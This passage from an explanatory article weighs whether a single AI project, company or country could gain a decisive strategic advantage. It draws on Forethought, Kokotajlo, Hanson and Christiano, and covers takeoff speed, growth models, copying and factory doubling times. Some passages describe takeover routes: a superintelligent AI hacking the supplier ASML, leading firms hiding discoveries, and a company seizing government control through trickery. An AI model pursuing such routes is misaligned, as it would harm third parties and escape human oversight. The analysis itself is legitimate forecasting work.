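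Forethought considers how a country could make such a lead permanent without attacking anyone. Almost all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, and nobody owns it. Suppose a country produced 90 per cent of the world's output when it reached the limits of technology. Other countries would normally catch up in technology, but if the leader had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, they would have only a ninth as much between them. It is less clear that a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources available in space. It would need a large advantage from being first, and other countries would have good reason to object.

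### Whether a lead would last

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that no single project was likely to get far ahead. He expected AI to improve through many small innovations by many developers, who would trade with one another and copy one another's work, so the whole world economy would speed up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly expected a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. People who hold this view often add that coalitions would form to counterbalance whoever was ahead.

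In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's takeoff speed but still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times, about four months.

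Kokotajlo thought a company could keep such a lead because it could use every published discovery while hiding its own. Spying wouldn't necessarily speed up just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its own bomb. He also expected rivals to find it harder to share AI research than to organise a trade embargo. If they did share their research, their coalition would in effect be another project that might dominate.

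In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 new ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone begins to innovate ten times as fast, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo's argument required the lead to still be three years at that speed, so the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

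An AI could accumulate advantages over its rivals only if it made a large share of the world's progress itself. If nine-tenths of its new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in time shrinks as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo concluded that dominance is much less likely when progress is spread among many projects, which is much of what Hanson had claimed.

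He didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He thought a single company that did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He added that a company that could gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and trickery wouldn't need to defeat it in a war. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

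### One country against the rest

Forethought asks whether a country could come to dominate just by growing faster. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate stay the same relative size. If growth accelerates, the larger economy can pull away. In Forethought's model, an economy that starts with output $Y_0$ has, after $t$ years, an output of

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

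where $k$ sets the pace. Suppose that one economy starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40 per cent, and choose $k$ so that the larger would become infinite after ten years.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

The smaller economy is always five years behind on the same curve. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they accelerate.

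Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so in this model the other three-quarters could trade with one another and grow faster. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States may be able to reach that share, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the US share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

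The stronger objection is that others can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce by announcing it with a graph of its results. Forethought expects AI companies to earn far more by selling their services abroad than by keeping them at home, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. A government could restrict these sales, and Binder reports that the United States briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. But to outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country would have to keep such restrictions in place at great cost to its own companies. Forethought thinks it could probably do so, but only with a determined and well-coordinated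 effort.

Kokotajlo answered this in a LessWrong discussion of the Forethought paper *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if only the leader had superhuman AI, other countries would copy its products at human speed, and each product would be obsolete before they finished copying it. The paper's author replied that other countries would have good AI too, which would speed up copying as well as invention. Once the leader's software reached a ceiling, other countries would soon have software about as good, and they could still catch up if factories took years to build.

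They largely agreed that the answer depends on how fast physical industry can grow. If it doubles every year, as Binder estimates, a six-month head start gives the leader only 1.4 times as much industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?* At that rate, the same head start would give the leader about 67 million times as much. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* objected that solar-powered factories can't double so quickly, because making anything takes energy. If a solar panel needs a year to generate the energy it took to make, a solar economy would need at least eight months to double, even if it put all its energy into making panels.

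Whether a company could outgrow the world depends on the same question. Forethought imagines a company that controls the only advanced AI and owns a trillion dollars' worth of robots and factories. If these doubled every month for nine months, they would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If they doubled once a year, the company would need almost nine years to pass the rest of the world. It would have to keep its monopoly on AI throughout, while the government could see it acquiring the means to build an army. Forethought considers this possible but unlikely.

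Suppliers could also demand a share of the gains. If a leading AI company needed ASML's machines, ASML might ask for much of the profit, or wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by hacking ASML, hiring away its staff or buying from its suppliers. ASML's bargaining position is much stronger when a rival AI company is close behind the leader.

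### Evidence that would separate the views

Most of what divides these writers is measurable, at least in principle.

| What to measure | Suggests shared growth | Suggests one dominant agent |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's share of important AI research | Small, with most of its ideas coming from outside | Around 30 per cent or more |
| How long rivals take to match the leader's best system | Less time each year | The same time or longer, while progress accelerates |
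| What the leader sells | Its best systems, to customers in many countries | Only older systems |
| Doubling time of robots and factories | A year or more | Weeks or a few months |
| Who profits from new technology | Suppliers and foreign manufacturers as well as AI companies | Mostly one AI company or country |
| People needed to keep AI running | Millions, in many countries | A few thousand, under one authority |

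Over the next few years, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable those robots are. Lee would focus especially on the robots' cost and repairs, and Cotra on how far machines have taken over the work at companies such as TSMC. If robotics stagnated, she would expect AI to take longer to become self-sufficient through robots. But she also thinks a superintelligent AI might design tiny self-copying machines based on biology, in which case the number of humanoid robots would give little warning.

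The size of the leader's advantage may be harder to observe. Kokotajlo predicted that leading AI companies would "go quiet" early in a takeoff and keep their best discoveries to themselves. Outsiders would see only the systems each company chose to release, so they might struggle to tell whether the leader was pulling away or its rivals were catching up.
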